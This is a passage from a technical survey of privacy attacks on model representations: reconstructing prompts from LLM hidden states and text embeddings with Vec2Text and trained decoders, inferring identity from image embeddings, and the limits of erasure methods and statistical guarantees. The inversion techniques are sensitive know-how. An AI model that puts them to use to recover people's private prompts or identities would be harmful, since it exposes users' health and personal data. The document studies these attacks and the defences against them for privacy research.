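An attacker without the model's weights can't search directly for the input, but a trained decoder can sometimes reconstruct it. Dong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could submit prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and see the resulting hidden states, and trained a decoder on those pairs. It exactly recovered 61.4% of prompts that averaged 26 tokens and resembled its training data. On another collection with an average of 89 tokens, it recovered 13.0%. It recovered none at 177 tokens, although the token F1 was still 72.9. A decoder trained on general conversation also did much worse on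 programming questions.

A secret model may be a modified version of a public one, and Dong and colleagues could usually recognise the public original from the hidden states. Searching for the input with a copy of the original, adjusted to imitate the secret model, gave a token F1 of at most 43. A decoder trained on Llama 3.1 did better, reaching 78.6 on mental-health prompts when they applied it to the related Llama 3.

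### From recovered text to a person

Different prompts almost surely give different activations, so the activations identify anyone the text identifies. For example, a message with a name and a diagnosis identifies a patient. A single question like "What are the symptoms of gout?" doesn't identify anyone, but the recurring topics in a long series of such messages may identify the writer, as happened with the developers in Pham and colleagues' study.

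Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the law should protect stored hidden states in the same way as the prompts. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's 2024 argument that a language model's weights are not personal data. That argument covered training data but not the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt.

Recovering a prompt can be infeasible even when its representation is unique. The theorem applies even to the last token's hidden state alone, but SIPIT needs the hidden states of all the tokens. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, SIPIT has to try at most 1.28 million candidates for a ten-token prompt. An attacker with only the last hidden state can't check one token at a time, and there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient attack on that single state to future work. An attacker with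 a shortlist of likely prompts doesn't need one, because they can run each prompt through the model and compare the hidden states.

### One vector for a whole passage

The single vector that a search tool stores for a passage combines the information from all its tokens. This *pooling* prevents a token-by-token attack. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best methods in 2020 could recover only an approximate set of words from such a vector, without their order.

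Morris and colleagues then introduced Vec2Text, which combines a trained decoder with a search and needs only queries to the encoder. One model generates a first guess at the text from its vector. The attacker encodes the guess, and a second model rewrites it using the target vector, the guess's vector and the difference between them. The attacker repeats the encoding and rewriting for up to 50 rounds and can keep several candidate texts, favouring those whose vectors are closest to the target.

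With the open encoder GTR-base, the attack's first guess never exactly matched a 32-token Wikipedia passage, but after 50 rounds of revision, keeping several candidate versions at a time, it recovered 92.0% of the passages exactly. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of 32-token web passages and 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the released attack models in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and got 94.0% for GTR-base and 8.1% for the longer OpenAI passages. The attack depended heavily on the text being similar in length to the training passages. A model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages. The same model reconstructed 36% of easy passwords, such as "mafia4", and 4% of hard ones, without specific training on passwords.

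Elaasar and Lopes used Vec2Text in their attack on short health prompts, and also tried it on other encoders and kinds of text. The table shows the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly.

| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
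| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Elaasar and Lopes limited the attacker to five rounds and one version of the text at a time. GTR-base scored 9.0% on Wikipedia in their test, compared with 92.0% in 2023. The passages and training data also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the limits on the attacker, so the newer figures are a poor guide to what a patient attacker could recover.

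### Noise and rounding

Adding a little random noise to each vector is one possible defence. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced their attack's BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words, to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each number to 8 bits also helped, lowering BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection without changing search quality. But their attack models had been trained on unrounded vectors, and an attacker who knows about the rounding could train a new one.

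In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for noisy vectors. They explain that Vec2Text struggles because, if the encoder adds fresh noise each time, the difference between the target and the guess contains noise from both. For a vector of 768 numbers, this raises the typical size of the noise from 0.28 to 0.39, which can obscure the remaining difference in meaning.

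The attacker sees only noisy vectors, but can estimate the noise level by submitting the same text repeatedly. This estimate is enough to train a network that removes much of the noise before the vectors go to Vec2Text. BLEU was about 154% higher than with Vec2Text alone on the same noisy vectors. Most of the text may still be unrecovered if the starting score was low, but the noise gave less protection than the earlier tests suggested.

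Noise also protects some models more than others. *DeepInvert* (2026) reports that one defence added noise of the same average size, 0.056, to the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 27B. Llama's hidden states were about 6.5 times as large as the noise, while Qwen's were only 1.5 times as large, so the attack worked better on Llama.

The type of attack also matters. When Dong and colleagues added noise to hidden states, their search recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest noise level they tested, but their trained decoder still worked. Stronger noise in the model's input stopped the decoder, but it also reduced the model's score on a standard multiple-choice exam to chance.

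Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested whether an attacker could identify which of 500 candidate prompts had produced a single noisy hidden state from Mistral 7B. When the attacker ranked candidates by ordinary distance, one carefully shaped noise pattern reduced its success to 7%, compared with 93% to 95% for simpler patterns that did as much damage to the model's predictions. An attacker who knew the pattern and gave less weight to the noisiest directions succeeded every time. None of the 1,536 noise patterns Bell tested was both moderately private against the informed attacker and moderately useful.

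### Meaning without the picture

An attacker can learn what a photograph shows without rebuilding it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, did this with a form of retrieval. They trained a model on public captioned photographs to match image vectors with short descriptions, such as who is doing what. To attack another company's encoder, they fitted a matrix *W* that converts its vectors into their own, by minimising

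‖E_A − E_V W‖²

where the rows of E_V and E_A are the two encoders' vectors for the same images. The attacker therefore needs some images with vectors from both encoders, but not the victim encoder's weights. After the conversion, the attacker retrieves the closest descriptions and has a language model turn them into a caption.

Chen and colleagues recovered information about objects, attributes and relations from all the encoders they tested, including CLIP and models from Google, Cohere and Nomic. The recovered descriptions were often inexact but had much the same meaning as the correct ones.

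Their tests measured the content of scenes, not the identity of the people in them. A description such as "man riding horse" contains few identifying bits, though mentioning a uniform or an unusual vehicle could add more. Rebuilding a recognisable face is harder, and George and colleagues could not do it from CLIP vectors.

### Scoring a reconstruction for identity

Similarity to the original is a poor measure of how well a reconstruction identifies someone. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. It reproduced only 26.0% of the notes exactly, but recovered the patient's full name in 89.2% of them. Vec2Text's first guess, before any rewriting, recovered 10.8% of full names. A small error in the text can also produce the wrong surname, as when "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson" in one note.

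For text, a researcher can count correctly recovered names or run an authorship test on the result. For a face or a voice, a recogniser has to decide whether the reconstruction matches the person. A fair test needs several precautions:

- *An independent recogniser.* A search produces inputs that match according to the encoder under attack, even if they look like nobody. The recogniser should be a different model that played no part in the attack.
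- *A different sample of the person.* If the recogniser compares the reconstruction with the original photograph, it may match the lighting or the background.
- *A shuffled baseline.* The researcher gives the decoder representations of the wrong people and scores the results in the same way.
- *A ceiling.* The recogniser's score on the original inputs shows how much a perfect reconstruction could achieve.

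Suppose a face recogniser matches 30% of reconstructions to the right person, at a threshold that accepts 1% of pairs of photographs of different people. If about 1% still match after the representations are shuffled between people, the representations clearly encode identity. If 25% still match, the decoder is producing a generic face that resembles many people, and the representations account for only about 5 of the 30 percentage points.

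Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that their study lacks such a baseline. This matters little for whole prompts, since a decoder that ignored the vector would write the same text every time and could not match nearly half of a varied set of health prompts. It matters much more for traits, because a decoder that always wrote "male" could get about half of the sexes right. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) reports recovering 98% of ages and 99% of sexes from the vectors of clinical notes, without querying the encoder. The result for age is the stronger evidence, because a decoder that always wrote the same age would seldom be right.

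Even a low score after all these precautions can't replace direct identification and matching tests, as Chae and Son's office sensor showed.

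## Removing identity from features, and what a linear certificate covers

If a model's representations reveal people's identities, its developer can try to remove that information and keep the rest. *Erasure* transforms finished representations so that attackers can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The encoder stays unchanged, so a developer can easily add erasure to a running system. Some methods come with a *certificate*, a stated upper limit on what a defined class of attackers can learn, along with the assumptions behind it. The best-understood certificates cover *linear* attackers, which make predictions from a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation.

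### Why equal means stop a linear classifier

As before, *Z* is the representation and *S* is the person, or a trait such as sex. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers predicting *S* from *Z* do no better than a constant guess exactly when the mean of *Z* is the same for every class of *S*.

A linear classifier computes a score for each class, b + AZ, where *b* is a fixed list of numbers and *A* is a matrix of weights. The proof applies to any loss that is *convex* in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of several sets of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. The usual loss for probes is convex. Suppose that every class has the same mean, so that E[Z | S = s] = E[Z] for every class *s*. The proof has three steps:

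1. *Average within a class.* By convexity, the average loss on a class is at least the loss on its mean: E[L(b + AZ, s) | S = s] ≥ L(b + A·E[Z | S = s], s).
2. *Substitute the common mean.* The right-hand side becomes L(b + A·E[Z], s).
3. *Compare with a constant.* The scores b + A·E[Z] are the same for every input, so a classifier that always gave these scores would have an average loss at least as low.

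Conversely, if the class means differ, some small change in the weights lowers the usual loss below that of the best constant guess.

A nonlinear attacker can still identify people when their mean vectors are equal. Suppose Ana's recordings produce the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, and Ben's produce (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Both means are (0, 0), so logistic regression gives each person a probability of 50% for every recording. But all of Ana's vectors lie inside a circle of radius 2 and all of Ben's lie outside it, so a classifier that uses this circle as its boundary identifies the speaker every time.

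The theorem limits the average loss of linear classifiers, but some linear rules can still match people. For example, an attacker who answers "Ben" whenever the two numbers add up to more than 2 accepts (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are half of Ben's vectors, and none of Ana's. This gives a true accept rate (TAR) of 50% with no false matches. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because it minimises average loss and the constant guess already does that. But an attacker can search for such thresholds directly, so the certificate doesn't limit the TAR at a low false accept rate (FAR).

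### Changing the representation as little as possible

Many transformations equalise the means. Replacing every representation with the same vector does so, for example, but destroys everything else too. Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest change that any *affine* transformation can make, meaning one that multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. Their method, LEACE, first *whitens* the data, which rescales it so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. It then finds the directions in which the class means differ, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original:

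r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[Z])

Here *W* is the whitening matrix, *W⁺* reverses it, and *P* keeps only the directions in which the whitened class means differ. Belrose and colleagues proved that no affine transformation equalises the class means with a smaller average squared change to the features.

Whitening lets LEACE erase a class with less change to the representation. Suppose a representation has two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the class means differ only in the first number. Setting the first number to 0 erases the class, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second. The second number has the same mean in every class, so the replacement does too, and the average squared change is only 0.36.

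The certificate covers only the classes whose means the developer equalised, and its accuracy depends on how well the developer's samples estimate the true means. That may be enough for sex, because a new speaker belongs to one of the same classes. For identity, each new person is a new class whose mean nobody has equalised. Adding people to the list doesn't solve this, because equalising the means of *k* people can remove *k* − 1 directions from the features. With vectors of 512 numbers, a list of 513 people could remove every direction.

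### A projection for faces it has never seen

George and colleagues, who work at the identity-verification company Persona, tried to get around this by assuming that people differ mostly along the same directions. If so, a developer could learn the directions from some people and remove them for everyone. Their method averages each training person's vectors, subtracts the overall average, and finds the *r* directions in which these personal averages vary most. If the columns of *U* are these directions, the erased vector is

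z̃ = Pz / ‖Pz‖, with P = I − UUᵀ

The matrix *P* removes the directions, and the division rescales the result to length 1.

They tested four encoders not trained to recognise faces: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD. The two DINO models learn from unlabelled images, and SSCD detects copies of images. The projection removed 256 of DINOv2's 768 directions, 192 of DINOv3's 384, and 192 of the 512 in each of CLIP and SSCD. For comparison, they also attacked two face-recognition models, ArcFace and AdaFace, without erasure.

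The photographs came from two public collections, CelebA and VGGFace2, with 20 photographs per person. In each collection, 320 people were used for training, 80 for setting the threshold and 80 for testing, with no overlap. The attacker used ridge regression, a linear method, to learn a projection that brings photographs of the same person together, and then compared pairs by cosine similarity. The target FAR was 1 in 10,000. The table gives the TAR when the attacker had 16 photographs per person, averaged over five random divisions of the photographs.

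| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | – | 79.6% | – |
| AdaFace | 94.2% | – | 66.1% | – |

The two face recognisers show that the attack works when a representation makes identity easy to read. The other encoders revealed far less about identity, even before erasure. Erasure only slightly reduced performance on unrelated tasks. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, CLIP and the DINO models kept 97% to 100% of their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. SSCD, which was not designed for that task, kept 85% of its accuracy there and at least 95% of its ability to find copied images.

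George and colleagues ran LEACE on the same usefulness tests and got nearly identical results, but they ran matching tests only on their own projection. Their results therefore don't show which of the two hides identity better.

### How near is near chance?

After erasure, CLIP's TAR on CelebA is still 13.0% at a FAR of 1 in 10,000. An attacker who guesses would accept 0.01% of true matches at that FAR, so CLIP's result is 1,300 times chance, although the abstract describes linear access after the projection as "near-chance". By the earlier calculation for weak matches, a match would still multiply the attacker's odds by about 1,300, compared with about 2,000 before erasure. Even the best results after erasure, at 0.5%, are 50 times chance. George and colleagues chose the number of directions to reach a target such as a TAR of 5% or less, which CLIP missed on CelebA.

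The test is also too small to measure the rate it aims for. CelebA provided about 6,400 pairs of photographs of different people, so a single false match gives a FAR of 1.6 in 10,000, above the target. The test could not distinguish a true FAR of zero at the chosen threshold from one several times the target. The paper's protocol calls for at least 10,000 such pairs when setting the threshold. The threshold-setting group also had 80 people, so it probably had too few pairs on CelebA as well.

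Other results in the same paper suggest how much noise this causes. One experiment repeated the CLIP test on CelebA with the same number of training people and the same 16 photographs, but with three random divisions instead of five. The projection lowered TAR from 7.3% to 3.5%, compared with 19.8% to 13.0% in the main results. CLIP's TAR was 3.5% when the projection was learned from 320 people, 6.7% with 640 and with 1,280, and 1.5% with 2,000, although learning from more people should help. In one VGGFace2 test, where the attacker had one photograph per person, a projection learned on CelebA seemingly raised CLIP's TAR from 3.5% to 13.0%. The projection probably reduces what a linear attacker can get from CLIP, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

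The equal-means theorem doesn't support George and colleagues' description of the projection as a certificate against linear attackers. The means of 320 people can differ along up to 319 directions, so removing 192 may not equalise the means even for people in the training set. Rescaling can also make equal means unequal. In one dimension, if Ana's values are −1, −1 and 2 and Ben's are 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but rescaling every value to length 1 changes the means to −1/3 and 1/3.

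The theorem is also limited to classifiers that look at one vector, whereas a matching attack compares two. Suppose Ana's vectors are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), equally often, and Ben's are (0, 1) or (0, −1), equally often. Both means are zero. Two vectors from the same person have a cosine similarity of 1 half the time, but a vector from Ana and one from Ben always have a similarity of 0. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts half of the true matches and no false ones.

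To check for nonlinear leakage, George and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same matching task. On CLIP's CelebA vectors, its TAR fell from 26.9% to 0.5% after erasure. The 0.5% reflects a weak attacker, because ridge regression still reached 13.0% on the erased vectors, and a network of this kind can imitate a linear method, so it should have done about as well if it had trained well. On VGGFace2, the network did worse than ridge regression even before erasure, at 2.3% against 14.1%. This may be because its input contained too little information, since an appendix describes it as working on cosine similarities between embeddings, not on the embeddings themselves.

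Their evidence that one projection works for many datasets is mixed. In most tests, a projection learned on one collection protected the other about as well as one learned on the other collection itself. The best-aligned pair of directions from the two collections also had a cosine above 0.99 for every encoder. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random subspaces of the same size would also contain closely aligned directions. For DINOv3, the projection removes half of the 384 dimensions, and two random 192-dimensional subspaces would almost always contain a pair that close. For CLIP, the best-aligned pair from random subspaces would reach about 0.97.

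The paper's discussion is more careful than its abstract, which refers to "strong privacy guarantees". George and colleagues acknowledge that the projection does not guarantee protection against nonlinear or generative attacks. They add that it targets only differences between means, that other identity cues may remain, and that a demographically unbalanced training set could affect it. They also say the neural-network test is not a nonlinear certificate, since a more expressive model with enough data could recover the remaining identity information.

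### Four attempts to rebuild the face

The Persona study also tested whether an attacker could reconstruct faces from the embeddings, using four published attacks:

- *DiffMI* generates 1,000 faces with a diffusion model, picks the three whose embeddings are closest to the target, and adjusts them to get closer.
- *ALSUV* searches the inputs of StyleGAN2, another face generator, for a face that matches the target.
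- *Vec2Face* trains a network to draw a face from an embedding.
- *Bob* measures the target's similarity to 99 chosen faces, calculates an embedding from these scores, and decodes it into a face.

The evaluation then used ArcFace and AdaFace to check whether each reconstruction showed the right person. Reconstructions from the face recognisers' own embeddings passed 67% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack. For the other four encoders, DiffMI almost never succeeded, and the remaining attacks succeeded in 1% to 9% of cases. Erasure made little consistent difference. For CLIP, the success rate rose from 6.0% to 6.5% with Bob, stayed at 5.0% with Vec2Face, and fell from 7.0% to 2.0% with ALSUV, though with only 100 targets.

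These low rates may reflect no identity information at all. George and colleagues set the judges' thresholds at the equal error rate, which is much looser than a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, so some reconstructions would pass by accident. They report no baseline with shuffled embeddings to show how many.

The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. Bob's decoder was trained to generate faces from ArcFace's embeddings, and George and colleagues used it unchanged for the other encoders, so its failure on CLIP is weak evidence about CLIP. Vec2Face is a fairer test because George and colleagues trained a new version for each encoder.

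Another experiment suggests that similarity between these encoders' embeddings depends more on the setting than on the face. George and colleagues compared a photograph with two others, one showing the same person somewhere else and one with a different person's face pasted into the same scene. The second picture's embedding was more similar to the original's. After erasure, the similarities shifted towards favouring the picture of the same person. This may be because a celebrity's photographs often share a kind of setting, so the personal averages and the directions the projection removes include background as well as face. If so, the projection removes some information it was meant to keep and leaves some it was meant to remove.

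### Erasure against nonlinear attackers

Adversarial training, used in the 2019 speech-recognition experiment, can in principle hide an attribute from nonlinear classifiers, because the opposing classifier can be a neural network. But a classifier trained afterwards may still recover the attribute, according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), which cites a 2018 study by Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg as evidence.

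Kernel methods compare representations using a *kernel*, a similarity measure that corresponds to comparing longer lists of features computed from the original numbers. A linear classifier on those features can have a curved boundary in the original representation. If the features include squares, the rule x² + y² > 4 is linear in x² and y², and it separates Ben's vectors from Ana's in the first example.

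In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended linear erasure to the features of a kernel. They trained a projection to hide the attribute in those features while training a linear classifier to recover it. They also trained a network to produce a vector in the original format whose kernel features match the erased ones, so that other systems can use it.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested kernel erasure on gender in two kinds of text representation, GloVe and BERT. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy. Kernel erasure stopped classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover the information. The researchers concluded that completely removing a nonlinearly encoded attribute was still an open problem.

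In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain why the protection didn't transfer. Linear erasure on a kernel's features stops only attackers who are linear on those features, and an attacker can apply another nonlinear function to them. This is the same weakness the equal-means certificate has, but in a larger space.

One response is to make the whole distribution of representations the same for every class, not just the mean. If the distributions match perfectly, no attacker of any kind can tell the classes apart. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that reduces a measure of the distance between the distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. In practice, training only makes this distance small, and they warn that a classifier might still find a difference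 in the means. They therefore offer a version that first applies a form of LEACE and then matches the distributions.

### Obliviator and attacks that failed for the wrong reason

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, also aims for full independence. It uses HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence that is zero only if two variables are independent, as long as the kernels are rich enough. In each round, a small network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the unwanted attribute while keeping it high for the information to be preserved. A second step rearranges the output to make the useful information easier to find, and passes it to the next round.

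Obliviator was tested on gender in short biographies and on race in two sets of tweets, where the dialect of the tweet stood in for the author's race. Ten attackers were trained on each representation, three neural networks and seven support vector machines (another kind of nonlinear classifier), and the most accurate was reported. On representations from a fine-tuned version of BERT, that attacker scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method and about at chance after Obliviator.

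The last few percentage points took the longest to remove. On ordinary BERT representations of the biographies, without using labels for the task being preserved, lowering the attacker's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

Akbari and colleagues' most useful finding for testing privacy claims came from a simplified version of the method, which used a single larger network and no repeated rounds. Neural-network attackers did no better than chance on its output, which would normally count as success, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and trained the neural networks again, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

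Akbari and colleagues report that reducing the dimensions often raised attackers' accuracy. By the data-processing inequality, this step can't have added any information about gender, so it only made the attack easier to train. They also found that, late in the erasure, a network with five hidden layers was near chance even on its own training data, which is harder to explain by poor generalisation.

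An attack can also fail because the attacker doesn't use what is publicly known about the defence. Simai and colleagues show this with toxicity, a different attribute, in the hidden states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. A new classifier identified toxic prompts from the original states with 86.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. MiMiC, an existing method that matches the averages and covariances of the two groups, reduced this to 71.3%. But MiMiC's transformation is reversible, and when the attacker undid it with the published formula, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Projections like LEACE permanently discard information, so they can't be reversed this way.

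### Several attackers on the newest method

Simai and colleagues propose a simpler method than Obliviator. One network compresses the representation into a code, and a second rebuilds the original representation from the code and the attribute. Because the second network receives the attribute separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence, as measured by HSIC, between the code and the attribute.

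After erasure on BERT representations of the biographies, an attacker could predict gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. A classifier could still predict the person's profession from the code with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator at a similar level of erasure.

They then tried to recover the hidden attribute from the codes with three other kinds of classifier. They used seven settings for the support vector machine and two for the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar known examples. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

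| Attacker | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets labelled by whether they mention a user | Race, tweets labelled by sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

No attacker was best everywhere. On the first set of tweets, the neural network scored 2.8 points above the baseline and the nearest-neighbour method scored 7.2 points above it. A developer who tested only the network would have reported less than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour method found. The results may also make the erasure look slightly better than it is, because Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best balance of usefulness and erasure.

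They also tested directly, without a classifier, whether code and attribute were independent. They split the held-out tweets into 20 separate samples and ran one test on each, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 20. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none of the 20 tests detected dependence in either set of tweets. With 5,000, 13 of 20 detected it in one set and 10 of 20 in the other. On the original BERT representations, all 20 detected it even with 1,000 tweets. So erasure left a weak dependence that was detectable only with larger samples.

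Simai and colleagues prove that if the code is independent of the attribute and the reconstruction is perfect, then the code reveals nothing about the attribute and keeps everything else. They note that the proof doesn't show that training meets these conditions, and in their own tests it didn't quite. The privacy part of the guarantee is also the same as the assumption of independence, which a developer would have to establish separately.

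### Why identity is harder to erase than gender

None of these nonlinear methods has been tested on identity. In these experiments, gender and race had two values each, with thousands of examples of each, and the people in the test belonged to the same groups as those in training. An identity eraser would have to work on people it has never seen, often with only a few samples of each person.

Completely erasing identity would also require erasing every trait that is fixed for each person, such as their native accent, because a representation that is independent of who somebody is must be independent of those traits. The traces of gender and race left in these experiments would therefore already count as identity leakage.

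Simai and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the information to keep is independent of the attribute to remove. That is rarely true of identity, since people differ in what they talk about and where they are photographed. Simai and colleagues gradually increased the overlap between the two kinds of information in a simulation. The attacker stayed at chance throughout, but the code lost more and more of the useful information that overlapped with the hidden attribute. That could include much of what makes the representation useful for a voice assistant or photo search.

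## Guarantees against every attacker

The equal-means certificate applies only to linear attackers, and tests of nonlinear erasure cover only the classifiers that researchers train. A guarantee against every attacker has to come from the distributions of the representations. If two people produce the same representations almost equally often, no attacker can reliably tell them apart, however much training data or computing power the attacker has.

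### The best possible attacker

Suppose an encoder has only three possible outputs, and women and men produce them at these invented rates:

| Output | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

Any rule for guessing someone's sex comes down to a list *F* of outputs for which the attacker answers "woman". The attribute inference advantage, as before, is the share of women who get that answer minus the share of men who do:

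advantage = Σ [p_w(z) − p_m(z)], summed over the outputs z in F

The sum is largest when *F* contains exactly the outputs that are more common among women. Here that is only A, so the best advantage is 20 points. Each column adds up to 100%, so the women's surplus in some outputs equals the men's surplus in others, and the maximum is half the total difference:

TV = ½ Σ |p_w(z) − p_m(z)|, summed over all outputs

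This is the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions. The best attacker's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ TV, or 60% in the example. An attacker cannot do better by making random choices, because that only averages over several lists.

A small total variation distance can still allow a serious leak. Suppose a system outputs the speaker's name one time in twenty and a constant the rest of the time. The distance between any two speakers is 0.05, which caps balanced accuracy for telling them apart at 52.5%, but an attacker can name the speaker in 5% of recordings without ever being wrong. In matching, total variation limits the true accept rate (TAR) minus the false accept rate (FAR), so a distance of 0.05 allows a TAR of 5% at a FAR of zero.

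### FARE: counting people in cells

Nobody can compute this distance directly for an ordinary encoder, because each output consists of hundreds of numbers and almost never repeats. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an encoder with only a few possible outputs. Its purpose is to guarantee fairness, meaning that no classifier trained on the representations, for example to make lending decisions, can approve two groups at very different rates. The gap between approval rates has the same formula as an attacker's advantage, so a bound on one also bounds the other.

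1. *Sort people into cells.* A decision tree asks questions about each person's data, and everybody who reaches the same leaf gets the same representation. One tree gave a single representation to everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. Training favours questions that help the task but leave the groups mixed.
2. *Count each group in each cell*, using people who played no part in building the tree.
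3. *Allow for luck.* The procedure replaces each observed share with the upper end of a confidence interval. A cell with 10 women among 20 people is compatible with a true share between 27% and 73%, while 500 among 1,000 narrows the range to 47% to 53%.
4. *Average over the cells.* If the groups are equally large, the best attacker names the majority group in each cell, so the average majority share is the attacker's accuracy. (The procedure corrects for unequal groups.) A third set of people shows how common each cell is, and the procedure adds a margin for error here too.

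The result is an upper limit *S\** on the best attacker's balanced accuracy, which limits the advantage to 2*S\** − 1. Jovanović and colleagues divided a 5% risk of error among the steps, so the limit holds with at least 95% confidence.

On health records with age as the protected attribute, one classifier was 79.3% accurate and had a gap of 26.2 points between the groups. The certificate capped the gap at 39.1 points for any classifier, so no attacker could guess the age group with more than about 70% balanced accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had gaps larger than 26.2 points, but none had a gap larger than 39.1.

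The certificates can be loose. When the researchers reused representations for five tasks the encoder had not learned and allowed a measured gap of up to 20 points, the certificates ranged from 48 to 73 points.

### Five requirements

Jovanović and colleagues argue that a practical certificate should:

- hold with high probability for the data the developer actually collected, not just on average over imaginary datasets;
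- hold for a finite number of samples;
- make no assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution;
- cover every classifier that somebody might train on the representations;
- give a useful number on real data. An advantage can't exceed 1, so a limit of 1 says nothing.

Much of the earlier work fails on finite samples. For example, Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved that an attacker who guesses a two-valued trait *S* from *Z* alone is wrong with probability at least

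H / (2 log₂(6/H)), where H = H(S|Z)

Zhang and colleagues use the same bound, which holds for every attacker but is loose. For a perfectly hidden trait that half the people have, H is 1 bit and the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 19%, although the true minimum is 50%.

The guarantee also requires H(S|Z), which nobody can measure directly. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues substituted the loss of an adversary they trained. A classifier's loss is at least H(S|Z), so this substitute can make the guaranteed error too high, especially if the adversary is weak.

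### When every person is a group

FARE can handle more than two groups by testing every pair and dividing the 5% risk of failure among the pairs. Jovanović and colleagues tried this with three groups, and it worked. If each of 10,000 people is a separate group, there are about 50 million pairs, so each test can have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing.

If the developer has 20 recordings of one person and none falls into a given cell, then at 95% confidence up to 14% of that person's recordings could still fall there. Correcting for 50 million tests raises that bound to 65%, which makes the certificate useless. The intervals also assume independent samples, and 20 clips from one recording session are not independent because they share a microphone and a room.

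More data would help with these problems, but not with people the developer has never recorded, since each is a new group with no samples.

Using few cells guarantees a limit on identification without any statistics. If *N* people are equally likely and the encoder assigns each input to one of *k* cells, no attacker can name the right person more often than *k/N*. With six cells and 100 people, the limit is 6%. Two representations from the same person allow 36 combinations, which raises the limit to 36%, and three allow 216, which removes it. The gaze grid in the eye-tracking study had 128 cells for 36 people, so this bound gives no limit even for a single representation.

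### Local differential privacy

Random noise can protect people who appear in nobody's dataset. *Local differential privacy* requires each person's device to randomise the data before release, so that any two inputs could plausibly have led to the same output. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it at level ε if, for all inputs *x* and *x′* and every set *O* of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

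Smaller values of ε give more privacy, and at ε = 0 the output is unrelated to the input. Later processing can't weaken the guarantee.

To see what this means for identification, suppose an attacker has 100 equally likely candidates and one released representation. If the best candidate would have produced it with probability *p*, each of the other 99 would have produced it with probability at least *p*/e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the best candidate is the right one is at most

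p / (p + 99p/e^ε) = e^ε / (e^ε + 99)

The privacy loss from several releases about the same person adds up. Each release can multiply the evidence for the right candidate by up to e^ε, so ten releases at ε = 1 give the same guarantee as one at ε = 10.

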